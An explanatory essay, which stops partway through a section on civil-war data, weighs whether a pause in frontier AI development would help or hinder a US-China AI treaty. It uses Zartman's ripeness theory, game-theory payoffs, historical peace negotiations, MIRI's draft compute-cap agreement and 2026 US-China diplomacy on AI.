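# Would an AI pause help or hinder a treaty? Ripeness theory, hurting stalemates and the pressure to negotiate

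## What is being argued about pausing AI and negotiating a treaty?

An AI pause is a temporary halt, by one party or several, to the development of more capable frontier AI systems. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and they can write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them in the United States or China, build these systems, and training a new one takes thousands of specialised chips. A pause would stop that training but need not affect the models people already use.

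Many advocates of a pause want it to lead to a treaty that would keep anyone from building dangerously powerful AI before researchers know how to control it. But a pause may not bring a treaty closer. Governments tend to put off painful compromises until having no agreement hurts more, and a pause might make it fairly comfortable to go without a treaty. In that case, no alarming new model would appear, ministers would turn to other business, and the talks would drift until the pause either lapsed or continued by default, without proper agreement.

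Supporters of a pause reply that nobody can negotiate a treaty like this in a hurry. Officials would have to settle which kinds of computing to forbid, how inspectors get into data centres and what happens to a country that cheats. While the race continues, each side has reason to fear falling behind during the talks, and a rule drafted for current models may not fit those released a few months later. A pause would give officials time to negotiate without either side losing ground.

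Few people have made the drift argument about AI directly. It extends the political scientist I. William Zartman's ripeness theory, in which opponents start serious negotiations when both feel trapped in a painful deadlock and both see a possible way out. The argument for time is closer to what advocates of a pause write, though their main reason for wanting one is usually that safety research is behind, with diplomacy second.

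### Pausing alone, pausing together, and a treaty

The word "pause" covers arrangements that would put very different pressures on a negotiator.

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops and hopes that its rivals will follow, or at least talk. The obvious risk is that they may catch up instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company drew level. This figure is rough and depends on how large the American lead is when the pause begins. Arms control negotiations can take much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991 after nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Whoever pauses alone is therefore under pressure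 to reach a deal before losing its lead, and its rivals are not.

In a mutual verified pause, the rivals stop together and each can check that the other has stopped. Checking is at least conceivable, because frontier training needs many expensive, specialised chips that few suppliers make. But the two powers must first agree on how to count chips, who may enter a data centre and what counts as a breach, which are some of the hardest questions in the treaty itself. So if a mutual pause did reduce the pressure to negotiate, it would do so only after the parties had done a good part of the work. The main questions left would be how long the restraint lasts and who else has to join.

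A permanent treaty would go further by binding states in law, setting up an institution to run the inspections and including countries beyond the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the US and China without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer reached the frontier, "likely in a couple of years". "Permanent" is a loose term, since most drafters want restrictions that last until AI is safe to build, and how such an agreement should end is also disputed.

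### What the proposals ask for

The best-known call for a pause, now mainly of historical interest, is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, which recognised serious risks from frontier AI but imposed no restrictions.

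The letter is weak evidence on whether a pause helps or hinders a treaty, because there was no pause and nobody was negotiating a treaty. It also called for laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which is a smaller task than negotiating a treaty and doesn't require diplomats.

Later proposals dropped the six-month limit. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other citizens signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They wanted the ban to hold until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and strong public support, but they did not specify how to implement the ban.

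Scher and colleagues supplied some in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose members think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In their draft agreement the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of its governing council. The central rule is a cap on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs:

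| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft's upper limit would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of one that was already public when they wrote. This is stricter than a plain pause, which would hold the frontier where it is, because new training would have to stay below the frontier, though existing models could remain in use.

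A cap on computing would not be enough, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For verification, member states would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

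Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they propose building up to the full agreement in stages from present conditions. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They plan to have a text ready for when leaders become alarmed enough to want one. Their plan leaves open what would alarm leaders that much, which a theory of when opponents start to negotiate might explain.

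They also argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips spread, supply chains loosen and AI begins to speed up its own development, any of which would make an agreement harder to police. An early pause might therefore help keep verification possible. It would have to cover more than training, because chips could still spread during negotiations if only training stopped.

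MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website has a more formal text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would set the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for training runs and a lower one, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce both. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move their larger chip clusters into declared sites.

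This text recommends against starting with smaller steps, meaning measures that keep open the option of stopping AI development later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late. It objects to half-measures that leave development running, which differs from the drift argument that a full stop would weaken the will to negotiate. In both cases, though, the worry is that governments will settle into an interim arrangement and never reach a lasting one.

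The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has also proposed a "Plan A". Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published a statement on pausing in June 2026.

### The diplomacy of 2026

President Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, President Xi came to Washington in September, and the two met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the work on AI, told an audience in New York that the two countries' leaders had never met face to face so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). AI moved up the agenda in the second half of the year, but none of the measures the governments announced was a pause.

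September was the busiest month. On the 20th, at talks in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system through which each country could alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he kept export controls on chips out of the offer. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Bessent also said in September that the United States could not pause.

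At the end of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the US and China announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements nearly match, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text had "in November 2026". An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some of the analysts it quoted valued the working-level contacts.

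Trump agreed to the alert system but said in the same meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article reports on a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to move forward in Shenzhen and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

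Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

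Bessent gave more detail the next day, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If both governments hold to it, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it limits only how militaries use AI, not how capable AI becomes. Bessent himself said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

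It is unclear whether the round of dialogue promised for November took place. The Reuters story covers the results of the Shenzhen trip in some detail but mentions no formal session. Competition intensified on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, when the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent.

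UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a deadline but not a pause. On 23 November he urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Trump's rejection of global regulation four days earlier is an obstacle to that plan.

As of early December 2026, the two leading AI powers talk regularly about AI and have agreed on a way to warn each other of accidents, but they are not publicly negotiating a halt. In mid-December, Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

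## When do opponents start to negotiate, according to ripeness theory?

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that opponents settle only when they cannot get what they want on their own and continuing to try is hurting them. They then take up proposals that have often been around for years. Zartman, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, built his theory in the 1980s, largely from wars in Africa. Most advice on ending a conflict concerns the terms, such as a fair compromise or a deal that leaves both sides better off, and he thinks it neglects timing. Good terms still matter in his account, but they don't lead to a settlement before the moment is ripe. On this view, MIRI's plan to have a treaty text ready before any government wants one makes sense.

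### The stalemate and the way out

For a conflict to be ripe, both parties have to believe that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful for both, though perhaps not equally or for the same reasons. Both must also see a way out, which means sensing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one too. They don't need to have a particular settlement in mind. Zartman uses "requitement" for the expectation that the other side will reciprocate concessions.

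Pain alone is therefore not enough to start negotiations. A government that is suffering badly but expects to win next year will keep fighting. One that has given up on winning may also keep fighting if it thinks the enemy would accept its concessions and offer none in return.

Ripeness depends on what the parties believe. They are in a hurting stalemate only if they think they are stuck, however high their casualties, and flimsy evidence is enough if it convinces them. Facts still influence what they believe, since heavy losses are hard to ignore and a mediator can keep pointing to them. In October 1995 the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke told Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, that his side had probably conquered as much as it ever would, and that continuing the war would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny". NATO had been bombing the Bosnian Serbs, partly to create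 the stalemate Holbrooke was describing.

Even experienced diplomats can disagree about whether a moment is ripe. Secretary of State James Baker visited Belgrade in June 1991 and decided that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough urgency or danger for serious talks. Holbrooke later called this a crucial misreading.

Zartman describes ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin. The parties or a mediator must also notice the opportunity and act on it, and sometimes they don't. A party that lets an opportunity pass may lose faith in a negotiated solution or recover its hope of winning.

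Zartman's claim covers only "serious" negotiations. He excludes talks that governments hold to rest their troops, rearm or placate an ally, but he concedes that it is hard to tell at the outset which kind is under way and that negotiators' motives may be mixed. Critics who find the theory circular have some reason to worry about this exclusion. He also limits the claim to the decision to open talks, so a negotiation that opens at a ripe moment and later collapses doesn't refute it.

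### The plateau and the precipice

Zartman uses two images to describe what pushes parties to negotiate. The plateau is the stalemate, "a flat and unending terrain without relief". The precipice is an impending catastrophe, the point where things will suddenly and predictably get much worse. A catastrophe that has just happened, or that the parties have narrowly escaped, can have a similar effect because they learn from it what to expect.

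People can keep putting up with a plateau, and Zartman notes that parties feel less urgency about using a ripe moment when it looks likely to last. A precipice gives them a deadline. Zartman regards it as a useful addition to the stalemate but leaves it out of the definition, whereas De Dreu's *Negotiating Deals* (2014) lists avoiding an impending catastrophe as a separate reason to open talks. The difference is important for AI because many people fear a disaster, but it is far from clear that the competitors feel stuck. On Zartman's version, a government that fears the precipice but still expects to win the race has no reason to negotiate.

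### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken

Zartman says that a hurting stalemate changes the game the parties believe they are playing, from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. He doesn't set out the payoffs, but W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook supplement, gives the standard rankings for both games. In the tables below, two opponents, A and B, each choose whether to compromise or hold out. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

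In a prisoner's dilemma the rankings are:

| | B compromises | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A compromises | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A holds out | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by holding out, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B compromises, and 2 instead of 1 if B holds out. The same is true for B, so both hold out and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both compromised. The people running a costly but bearable war can see their choice this way.

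Now suppose that the deadlock becomes so painful that each side would rather give way alone than let it continue. The two worst outcomes change places, and the game becomes chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face:

| | B compromises | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A compromises | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A holds out | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

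If A expects B to hold out, A should now give way and get 2 instead of 1. Holding out is no longer always the best choice, so each side has a reason to reconsider.

The two sides may still fail to compromise. In chicken, the stable outcomes are the two in which only one side gives way, because a driver who expects the other to swerve should keep going. Both sides therefore have an incentive to look more stubborn than they are, and if both bluff for too long they get the worst result. To reach the compromise where both get 3, they need a way to make concessions together and trust each other to keep them. This is why ripeness requires a way out as well as a stalemate.

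The change can also reverse. If something makes the deadlock bearable again, each side will again prefer it to giving way alone, and both can go back to holding out. The drift argument against an AI pause relies on this reversal, though Zartman was writing about wars.

### Angola and Namibia, El Salvador, South Africa

In the 1980s South Africa ruled Namibia and fought across the border in southern Angola, alongside the Angolan rebel movement UNITA. Cuban troops supported Angola's government, and the Soviet Union supplied it with weapons. Chester Crocker, the US Assistant Secretary of State for Africa, spent years trying to arrange a trade in which the Cubans would leave Angola and South Africa would leave Namibia and let it become independent.

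Zartman's essay collection *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2008) traces how the parties came to accept the idea. Both sides launched large offensives when the dry season began in July 1987. The Angolan attack failed, and UNITA and the South Africans moved against the Angolan base at Cuito Cuanavale. In November Angola's side decided in Moscow to double the number of Cuban troops. The new troops moved south, inflicted significant casualties on white South African soldiers and announced that they might pursue them across the border. But by March 1988 the battle for Cuito Cuanavale had stalled in the rains.

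Cuba and the Soviet Union had meanwhile signalled that they were tired of the war and would accept something like Crocker's trade. Angola's president proposed a meeting with the Americans in January, with Cubans present, and in March his government drafted a timetable for withdrawal. All the delegations met in London in early May. More heavy fighting followed in south-western Angola until late June, which Crocker thought confirmed the stalemate. The parties signed agreements in December.

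The case meets all the conditions the theory requires: an inconclusive escalation, the threat of a wider war and a formula that had been available for years. How much the fighting contributed to the outcome is harder to judge, because Moscow was cutting back its foreign commitments at the time for its own reasons.

By November 1989, El Salvador's civil war had gone on for about a decade, and talks in 1984 and 1987 had failed. That month the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla movement, launched its largest offensive. The rebels fought their way into the capital and other cities but could neither hold them nor set off a popular uprising. The government learned that its army could not protect the wealthy districts, let alone destroy the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, the UN diplomat who mediated, wrote afterwards that the offensive "codified the existence of a mutually hurting stalemate". He had contacted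 both sides within about a month of the offensive. They met in March 1990, reached the first of eight agreements in early April and ended the war in January 1992.

Crocker and de Soto are good witnesses, but they aren't independent of the theory. Crocker commented on a draft of Zartman's 2000 chapter, and de Soto later co-wrote *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook for mediators published by the United States Institute of Peace, with Zartman. Both men described the ripe moment after they knew the outcome. Crocker also wrote that "correct timing is a matter of feel and instinct", which offers little help in recognizing the next ripe moment.

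Zartman compares these two cases with eight others, from the Cuban missile crisis to Bosnia, and finds that in each a party escalated, failed to win outright and then turned to negotiation. The time between escalation and talks ranged from four days (Cuba, 1962) to six months (Iran and Iraq, 1974–75). But he picked conflicts that did lead to negotiations, and he says he has not established which escalations lead to talks and which lead only to more fighting.

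A treaty to head off dangerous AI would be preventive diplomacy, which looks unpromising if conflicts usually ripen through escalation. Zartman calls the ripe moment "the godchild of brinkmanship" and admits that prevention looks difficult, since it is hard for parties to feel trapped so early.

South Africa is Zartman's most encouraging exception. The white government and the African National Congress (ANC) negotiated the end of apartheid between 1990 and 1994 without a mediator, and Zartman thinks the prospect of catastrophe motivated them more than the casualties they had already suffered. The social psychologist Dean Pruitt writes in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (2015) that white leaders feared revolts in the black townships, periodic strikes, and a growing sanctions movement abroad. The ANC could not defeat the state militarily.

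So parties can sometimes act on a disaster they foresee, but white South Africans could extrapolate from losses they had already suffered. Strikes had damaged the economy, and sanctions had produced a financial crisis. Pruitt adds that the decline of the Soviet Union may also have hastened the negotiations.

### When pressure hardens a party

Hurting an opponent can also make it less willing to talk. Zartman calls this a resistant reaction and gives several reasons for it. Most people who meet opposition try harder before they consider giving up. People under attack also come to think worse of the attacker, which makes resistance feel justified. Those he calls true believers see suffering as proof of their cause's worth and agreeing to negotiate as a betrayal of it.

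Zartman's main example is the hostage crisis that began in November 1979, when Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The United States followed the logic of the hurting stalemate and expected Iran to bargain once the pressure became too painful. According to the research he draws on, Iranian leaders wanted the United States to admit that it had wronged their country, and they took each new form of pressure as a sign that it had not done so. More pressure therefore delayed the talks.

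Zartman also reports a more conventional explanation, that holding the hostages was worth more to Iran's leaders than releasing them until after the 1980 parliamentary election, when the hostages' value fell. He suspects that this change explains President Carter's eventual success better than any difference in how Carter applied pressure. The case shows that pain does not always lead to talks, but it is weaker evidence that pain prevented them.

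A resistant reaction is a problem for the theory because it can look exactly like the ordinary stubbornness that comes before a ripe moment. Zartman concedes that his theory doesn't indicate when a party will stop trying to break out of the stalemate and start looking for a deal. He argues that ripe moments are harder to find with true believers but do come eventually, because the believers or their followers "must eat too". That may be right for a long war, but it's less reassuring when the parties don't have years to wait.

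### Readiness theory

Pruitt's readiness theory mainly restates Zartman's ripeness theory in terms of how ready each party is, rather than whether the two parties together have reached a certain condition. In Pruitt's account, a party becomes readier to negotiate as it grows more motivated to end the conflict and more optimistic that talks would produce an agreement. Motivation rises when a party sees that it isn't winning, rises further when it sees that it is losing, and also depends on whether the conflict brings intolerable losses or risks. Pressure from powerful third parties also increases readiness, and strong enough pressure can force a party into talks it expects to fail.

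If readiness is a matter of degree, a party can be ready for exploratory contacts but not for formal negotiation, which requires more of it. Two governments can therefore hold a dialogue long before either is prepared to bargain. The American and Chinese exchanges on AI in 2026 look more like dialogue than bargaining.

Pruitt also explains where the sense of a way out comes from, which Zartman leaves rather vague. In South Africa, an executive of a British mining company arranged secret meetings in England between ANC officers and white academics close to the government. Over three years they shared their fears and aims and came to trust each other. The head of the white delegation told his wife he would trust the head of the ANC's delegation with his life. Nelson Mandela, still a prisoner, meanwhile held about 50 meetings with members of the government. Each set of talks made the other more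 believable. The government then recognised the ANC and freed political prisoners, and formal negotiation followed.

Pruitt thinks these contacts were friendly because each side needed the other's help to get something it wanted besides an end to attacks. In an early experiment of his that supports this idea, pairs of students repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma for money, with the payoffs presented in one of two ways. In the first version, a player who cooperated gave the other player 12 units and kept nothing, while a player who defected kept 6 and gave nothing. In the second, a player who cooperated earned 6 for each of them, while a player who defected earned 12 and cost the other player 6. Any pair of choices led to the same payoffs in both versions, yet students overwhelmingly cooperated in the first and defected in the second. A student game is very different from the conflict over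 apartheid, but the result suggests that people respond to how they seem to depend on each other, even when the underlying incentives are the same.

Pruitt predicts that signs of goodwill will encourage talks only if the party that receives them already wants to escape the conflict. Otherwise, that party may ignore them, or take them for weakness and press harder. A laboratory or country that paused AI development unilaterally would be sending such a sign, so by this reasoning its rival's response would depend on whether the rival already wanted out of the race.

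Readiness theory also deals with politics inside each party. Zartman originally required each side to have a valid spokesman, someone who could speak for it and make it comply. He later dropped this from the definition, though he still thinks productive talks need it. Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, looks at whole factions and argues that a conflict is ripe to the extent that a broad "central coalition" of people on both sides is ready to negotiate. The better organised or armed a side's extremists are, the broader the coalition has to be on that side. In the AI case, this would mean looking at companies, militaries and legislatures as well as presidents.

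The theory has lost some simplicity in exchange. It is also better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting new ones, and it was designed for conflicts between two parties. Pruitt based his ideas about optimism on three conflicts in which the parties reached an agreement (South Africa, Northern Ireland, and Israel and the Palestinians), without a comparison to secret talks that failed. *Readiness Theory* (2019) follows the same variables from first contacts to settlement in Aceh and Sudan, but both negotiations also succeeded.

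### Why the pressure has to last

A hurting stalemate can bring the parties to negotiate, but they may drop out and try again to win if the pressure eases too soon. In *Ripeness revisited* (2008), Zartman argues that they must keep feeling that pressure during the talks until the negotiators have turned their vague sense of a way out into a formula that both sides find more attractive than continuing the conflict. He calls such a formula a mutually enticing opportunity.

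When pain is the only thing pushing the two sides to negotiate, they tend to agree on whatever cuts their losses, usually a ceasefire, and leave the dispute unsettled. Zartman expects such agreements to break down once either side again thinks it can win. His examples include the collapse of the Vietnam settlement between 1973 and 1975 and an earlier deal in the Angolan war. South Africa agreed at Lusaka in February 1984 to pull its forces out of southern Angola, but the agreement left Namibia's future open, and within a few years the two sides were fighting the battles that led to the London talks.

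The most important case for a pause is a deadlock that is comfortable for the parties. Parties compare any offer with what will happen if they don't agree, which they know much better than how a new settlement would turn out. If having no agreement doesn't hurt, they can leave the dispute unresolved and avoid a risky decision. Zartman calls this a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate". He reports that in Angola, Mozambique, El Salvador and several other wars, one or both parties could live with the status quo, so they turned down a formula that they eventually accepted. Most of them didn't expect to win, but they could bear the conflict more easily than the terms on offer, often because foreign backers were paying some of the costs or ordinary people were suffering more than the leaders.

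Zartman argues that rebels in civil wars shouldn't be expected to give up violence before they have secured the concessions they want, because violence is the only thing they have to trade. They may offer a temporary truce to show the benefits of peace, but they usually have to return to fighting a few times to keep the talks moving. By this reasoning, an AI pause before any agreement on a treaty would prematurely remove the pressure to negotiate.

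The comparison with rebels is imperfect. Zartman says that states can make truces without endangering their existence, and the United States and China would still have their chips, their engineers and most of their bargaining power just after a pause began. He also thinks that violence can remain only a threat for most of the time the parties are negotiating, provided both sides believe it will resume if the talks fail. A pause could keep up some pressure in the same way if both governments feared that the race might restart. The pressure would fade if they came to expect the pause to continue whether or not they signed anything.

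## How well does ripeness theory explain and predict negotiations?

The worry that a pause would remove the pressure to negotiate depends on ripeness theory being right about what that pressure does. Political scientists have criticised the theory since the early 1990s and tested it on single conflicts and on large sets of wars. The results support parts of it, but the theory is much less useful for forecasting than the idea of a "ripe moment" suggests.

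### Is the theory circular?

If analysts call a conflict ripe because the parties negotiated, they can't then use ripeness to explain the negotiations. Marieke Kleiboer made this criticism in 1994, and Zartman names several other scholars who share it, including Roy Licklider and Barbara Walter, who study how civil wars end.

Zartman answers that ripeness depends on what the parties believe, not on what they do next, so an analyst could look for it without knowing the outcome. The evidence would be leaders saying that they are suffering, stuck and unable to bear the harm of further escalation, together with figures on casualties and material losses. The analyst would also need signs that each side thinks the other would make a deal.

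This answer works logically, but analysts have mostly labelled conflicts ripe or unripe after the outcome was known, and Zartman sometimes does so himself. He calls for research into why Bosnia was not ripe for a settlement in the summer of 1994 but was ripe in November 1995. This assumes the classification that the research ought to test.

Bosnia in 1995 isn't an obvious stalemate either. By that autumn, NATO bombing and foreign military aid had turned the war against the Bosnian Serbs, and President Izetbegović believed he was close to another military success, according to the US State Department's internal history. American negotiators got him to settle partly by threatening to withdraw US support. An analyst who knew in October what Izetbegović believed might well have called the conflict unripe.

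Kleiboer proposes replacing ripeness with the parties' willingness to negotiate. Zartman objects that this keeps the parties' perceptions but drops the stalemate that is supposed to cause them. He has a point, since saying that parties negotiate when they are willing to is closer to circular than ripeness theory is.

### Can anyone recognise ripeness in advance?

Zartman claims to identify the ingredients of a ripe moment, not to predict when one will arrive. He thinks social science can't do better as long as people are free to make mistakes. Even this claim is useful only if someone can detect those ingredients at the time.

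Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*, studied the Middle East, the Balkans and West Africa using event data (records of who did what to whom and when). They found ripeness and hurting stalemate attractive as metaphors but doubted that researchers could easily measure them. Critics who have applied the theory to the Northern Ireland peace process argue that both the theory and the information it requires are too subjective to predict when a conflict is ripe.

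Part of the difficulty is that leaders have an incentive to hide these beliefs. A government that privately doubts it can win will often say the opposite, because admitting weakness invites the enemy to demand more. Its real assessment may come out years later in memoirs, and Zartman takes much of his evidence from those written by diplomats. Intelligence services might learn it sooner, but they are unlikely to share it with outside forecasters.

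Other scholars define ripeness differently. James Goodby calls a situation ripe when a small push from outside could have large effects, though Zartman notes that nobody has yet worked out firm indicators for this. Daniel Druckman and Justin Green define ripeness as the point at which rebels calculate that their power is growing and the government calculates that its own is shrinking, while neither sees a change in its legitimacy. Their definition describes a shift in perceived power more than a deadlock, and some of the later statistical evidence fits it better than Zartman's.

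### Do leaders and factions matter more?

In Zartman's summary, Stephen Stedman's 1991 study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe argues that some but not all of the parties must perceive a hurting stalemate, and that the military's view is crucial within each party. Sometimes a foreign patron recognises the stalemate before its client does. A new leader may see a stalemate that a predecessor in the same circumstances did not. The catastrophe a leader fears may be losing power to a domestic rival rather than losing the war. Daniel Lieberfeld later applied the points about leaders and their rivals to South Africa and the Middle East.

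Zartman accepts most of this as a refinement of the theory. He argues that a change of leader can matter because it changes what the party perceives. That keeps the theory consistent but makes prediction harder. If a new president can make a conflict ripe without any change on the ground, a forecaster may learn more from when elections are due than from how much the conflict is hurting each side.

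Stedman also observes that every party may enter talks expecting to win through the settlement, although some will be wrong. This is harder to reconcile with Zartman's theory. Parties that each expect to win the first election after a war may have given up on military victory, but they negotiate because they are optimistic about the peace, and that optimism need not rest on a willingness to share power.

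### Does waiting for ripeness excuse inaction?

Zartman acknowledges another criticism, that governments can use the theory as an excuse to do nothing. He quotes a statement that illustrates this, though he doesn't present it that way. In May 1992 Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the situation in Azerbaijan, which was fighting Armenians over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, was "not ripe" for certain mediation efforts. Most of the conflict's deaths came after that. Caucasus Edition's *Unripe for Peace, Ripe for War* gives estimates of about 10,000 deaths from 1988 to 1992 and 15,000 in 1993 and 1994.

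Crocker, who mediated in Angola and Namibia, thought mediators should prepare for talks when a conflict is unripe. They can offer fresh ideas without getting stuck on details, establish some basic principles and become the channel the parties will use once they want to talk. By this reasoning, doubts about whether the US and China are ready for an AI treaty would be a reason to work on verification now.

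In 1997, the UN official Marrack Goulding argued instead that the United Nations had too few resources for every conflict, so the Secretary-General should recommend action only where it was likely to produce a good return. This is sensible for one overstretched organisation, but if every possible mediator reasons the same way, nobody will have prepared when a difficult conflict ripens.

### Nagorno-Karabakh and Cambodia

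Earlier or better mediation would not necessarily have saved lives in Nagorno-Karabakh. In *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, Mooradian and Druckman (1999) compared six attempts to mediate between Armenia, Azerbaijan and the Karabakh Armenians. They recorded nearly 4,000 events from 1990 to 1995 and scored each from +3, for a significant step towards peace, to −3, for substantial violence against an adversary. They then checked whether the level of violence changed after each attempt.

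It did not change after any of the six, but it differed significantly between the months before and after the heaviest fighting (April 1993 to February 1994). Mooradian and Druckman conclude that the results support the hurting stalemate as a condition for a ceasefire and for less violence.

This is some of the best evidence for Zartman's view that mediation achieves little before the parties are ready. It is weaker evidence that a stalemate made them ready, because the scores record what the parties did, not what they believed. Exhaustion could also explain the drop in violence. So could a lopsided result, since Armenian forces had by then captured large areas of Azerbaijan outside Karabakh. A before-and-after comparison would also miss any delayed benefit from the earlier mediations, such as contacts that proved useful in 1994. And the parties reached only a ceasefire, which left Karabakh's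 status unsettled.

Cambodia gives the theory less support. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, overthrew the Khmer Rouge and backed a new government in Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge and two smaller groups fought on with support from China and the United States, while the Soviet Union supported Vietnam and the new government. *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict* (Amer, 2007) therefore tested for a hurting stalemate at three levels: among the Cambodian parties, between Vietnam and its South-East Asian neighbours, and among the outside powers.

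After Vietnam withdrew its last troops in September 1989, neither Cambodian side could defeat the other. Amer calls this a stalemate but not a hurting one, because neither side was facing defeat or found its situation unbearable. In August 1990 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a framework for peace. In September the Cambodian parties accepted it as a basis for a settlement, but they made almost no progress for the next nine months. Between late June and September 1991 they resolved their main disputes and agreed to demobilise 70% of their forces. They signed the peace agreements in Paris that October.

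Amer thinks the breakthrough came because China and Vietnam were repairing their relations, which gave each Cambodian side reason to fear losing its patron. He allows that the parties may have seen a hurting stalemate approaching, but he can't be sure what they perceived. At the other two levels he finds no hurting stalemate. The outside powers compromised because their strategic interests had changed and they wanted better relations with one another. He concludes that ripeness theory has no overall explanatory value in this case.

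That verdict depends partly on how painful a stalemate must be to count as hurting. Amer requires the threat of defeat or an unbearable situation, whereas Zartman often describes a deadlock that is merely damaging and uncomfortable. Cambodia's war after 1989 might qualify under the looser standard. This disagreement supports the critics who say that nobody can measure ripeness reliably.

The outside powers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the theory, because they settled without being in much pain. The United States and China could conceivably reach an AI agreement the same way, as part of a general improvement in relations, even if neither found the race especially painful.

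### What happens when one side is winning?

Studies of one conflict can't show how often stalemates occur without leading to talks. Pechenkina and Thomas's *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars* used monthly data on 63 government-rebel pairs that fought in Africa between 1997 and 2010. The more battles ended in a draw, the sooner the rebels proposed negotiations. But draws did not predict when formal talks would begin; only rebel gains on the battlefield did.

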